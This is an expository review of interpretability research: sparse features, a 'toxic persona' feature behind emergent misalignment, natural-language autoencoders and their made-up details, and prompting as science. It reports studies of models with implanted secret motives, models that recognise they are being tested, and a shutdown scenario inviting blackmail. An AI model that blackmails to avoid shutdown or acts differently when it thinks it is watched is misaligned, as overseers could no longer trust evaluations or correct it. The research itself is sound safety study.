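$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

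Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not the features make sense to anyone. Afterwards, a person or a model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can predict when a feature will be active because it describes something that merely accompanies what the feature does, and the label may then fail on other kinds of text.

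In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's features before and after it learned the bad behaviour. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, had become more active. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and turning it down in the misaligned version improved that model's behaviour.

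That shows that the feature affects behaviour, but its name is based on the texts that activate it. A feature for hostile language, or for advice that would hurt the reader, might respond to the same quotations and have much the same effect when turned up. Some of the best evidence for a *character* is that training on insecure code mostly didn't cause misalignment when the users had asked for the code for a security class. A model that had only learned to produce harmful output should have become misaligned with or without that request, whereas one that infers what sort of person would write such code should become misaligned only when the writer is deceiving someone.

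Anthropic brought these ideas together in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is what users then talk to. The evidence for the different parts of this account varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some traits correspond to directions in the activations | Intervention: adding the direction produces the trait |
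| A "toxic persona" feature contributes to emergent misalignment | Intervention: turning it up or down changes the behaviour |
| The feature represents a character | Interpretation, based on the texts that activate it |
| Later training selects a character learned in pretraining | Interpretation, with some support from how training generalises |
| The character accounts for all of the model's goals | Open question |

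Testing the fourth claim properly would require pretraining several models on text with different characters, then giving them all the same later training. The account is most useful to practitioners for making predictions. For example, someone who thinks a prompt makes the model act like a bored expert would expect short answers to unrelated questions too, and can check whether the model gives them.

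### Turning activations into sentences

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English, so nobody has to name its features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

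$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reproduction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reproduction scores 1. Scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text that Claude had written, and then penalised the first copy for drifting from that style. They had asked Claude to write about what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text, which is partly why the descriptions read like reports of thoughts.

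The descriptions also contain made-up details. One for a couplet about a carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. In their tests, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that this share grew in other models, and they propose a training method that limits the growth.

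Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that even a description that is accurate about the text can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev that illustrates this. Descriptions from a similar tool identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

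### Four cases, and whether anyone needed the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know about these problems, so they checked their case studies with other methods. Four of them explain a puzzling behaviour.

In the first example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Descriptions of the model's activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before it writes the line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in a description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, about half of the completions rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. They acknowledge that the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

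Planning may also be less common than this case suggests. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families at more than ten sizes. At the end of the first line, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme in all three families. But when they altered the activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one example, the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions kept referring to Russian even before that point, and changing the vodka to champagne didn't stop the Russian reply. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. This strongly supports their explanation,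 though retraining a model without the faulty data would test it directly.

The third case involves a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. A separate method that traces how features influence the output supported this. (It also shows that a model can do some arithmetic without writing any steps.)

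In the fourth case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its working repeatedly came to 24. The explanation was that it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer. The researchers had suspected this before they used the tool.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tool may not have been necessary in any of the four cases. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. Both models' training ended before the case studies came out. A third model then checked where the published cause first appeared in each list:

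| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: top three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The most striking result is the one for the other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine which question would have led to the same observation in that case, yet Opus 4.1 named the cause among its first three guesses every time.

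The test has some weaknesses. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess. The models may also have seen the rhyme result in training, because Anthropic researchers had already published the same finding about Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. More importantly, an investigator with five plausible causes still has to work out which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to come up with roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses for nearly any odd behaviour, so they think choosing between explanations is the more important skill to improve. In their comparison on prompt edits, the activation tools didn't help with choosing either.

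The tools do better when the cause is hidden. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an AI agent investigates a model that Anthropic has given a secret motive. Agents with the new tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tools do better on hidden causes because an implanted motive appears in the activations as an out-of-place topic, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

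Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar split in a small model, Qwen3-8B. When they asked it for an author's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language, it nearly always did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. The activations evidently contained facts that the model couldn't report when asked. (The much stronger Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen using only the text.)

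In another test, they marked the right option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the 31st. Whenever Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge read a description of its activations at the final mark and had to say whether the mark had caused the error. Their improvements to the tool raised most of the other scores but not this one, and training beyond an early stage didn't raise it either. They think this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

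### Is prompting a science?

Holtzman and Tan think researchers have been too quick to treat internal evidence as the only serious kind. They compare a language model to a new organism that developers have trained rather than programmed, and regard prompting as the behavioural science of that organism. They suggest that a biologist who discovered an intelligent alien would learn many things by playing card games with it that dissection wouldn't reveal.

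They distinguish prompt engineering from prompt science, two activities that people often confuse. Prompt engineering is the search for a prompt that works well for one model and one task, without trying to understand why it works. A typical result is "This system prompt gets good summaries." Prompt science uses prompts to find and confirm regularities in a model's behaviour, and it must make falsifiable claims, such as "Adding 'let's think step by step' raises accuracy on mathematics benchmarks." The person typing the prompt may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases.

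One example is a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. An early study of GPT-4 reported a range of surprising new abilities, but later researchers varied the prompts systematically and found that some of these abilities were inconsistent. Models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. This pattern is evidence about the cause of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, because someone who understood the rule would find all the shifts about equally hard.

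Holtzman and Tan use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to describe what prompting and the study of internals are each good for. The computational level is about what a system does and why, the algorithmic level about the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level about how the hardware, or here the network, carries them out. They think prompting is strongest at the computational level and the study of internals at the implementation level, and that the two meet at the algorithmic level.

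Holtzman and Tan acknowledge that prompts are sensitive to small changes in wording, but argue that this gives scientists more to study, even though it makes prompt engineering harder. When critics object that findings don't carry over to other models, they reply that testing other models is how researchers separate general facts from quirks. Both replies are reasonable, provided that people do the tests. Holtzman and Tan also claim that prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for, while the study of internals has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues' guessing experiment, published a year later, lends this claim some support.

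The strongest reply is that the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, as one of Holtzman and Tan's own examples shows. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. When they looked inside, they found that some networks add the numbers by combining rotations around a circle, while others use a different method. Networks using different methods can give identical answers to every question, so their answers can't reveal which method each one uses. Letter counting is a less clear-cut example, but a model that had no information about letters and one that failed to use it could both answer "1" every time, and researchers needed probes to show which description fits Qwen.

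For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's letter counts needs to know its error rate, and the remedy is the same under both descriptions. It does matter when the mechanisms would produce different behaviour in untested situations, or when a developer needs to know which part of the model to fix.

The other difficulty is that editing the prompt can't cleanly isolate some causes. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and this can change what they do. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that models "do not suffer from observer effects", which Holtzman and Tan give as one reason models are easier to study than people. Making the test more realistic doesn't isolate the effect of this recognition. Rewriting an exam question as a message from a chemist, for example, also changes its tone, length and format.

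Detecting whether Claude knows it is being evaluated is one of Anthropic's main uses for natural-language autoencoders. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that Claude knew this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal signals about being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved the same way.

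In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it the opportunity to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included a mention of one. If researchers suppressed the activations behind those descriptions and Opus 4.6 then resorted to blackmail, that would show that the activations had influenced its good behaviour. The researchers would still have to find out whether the activations represented "this is a test" or only "this story is suspiciously neat".
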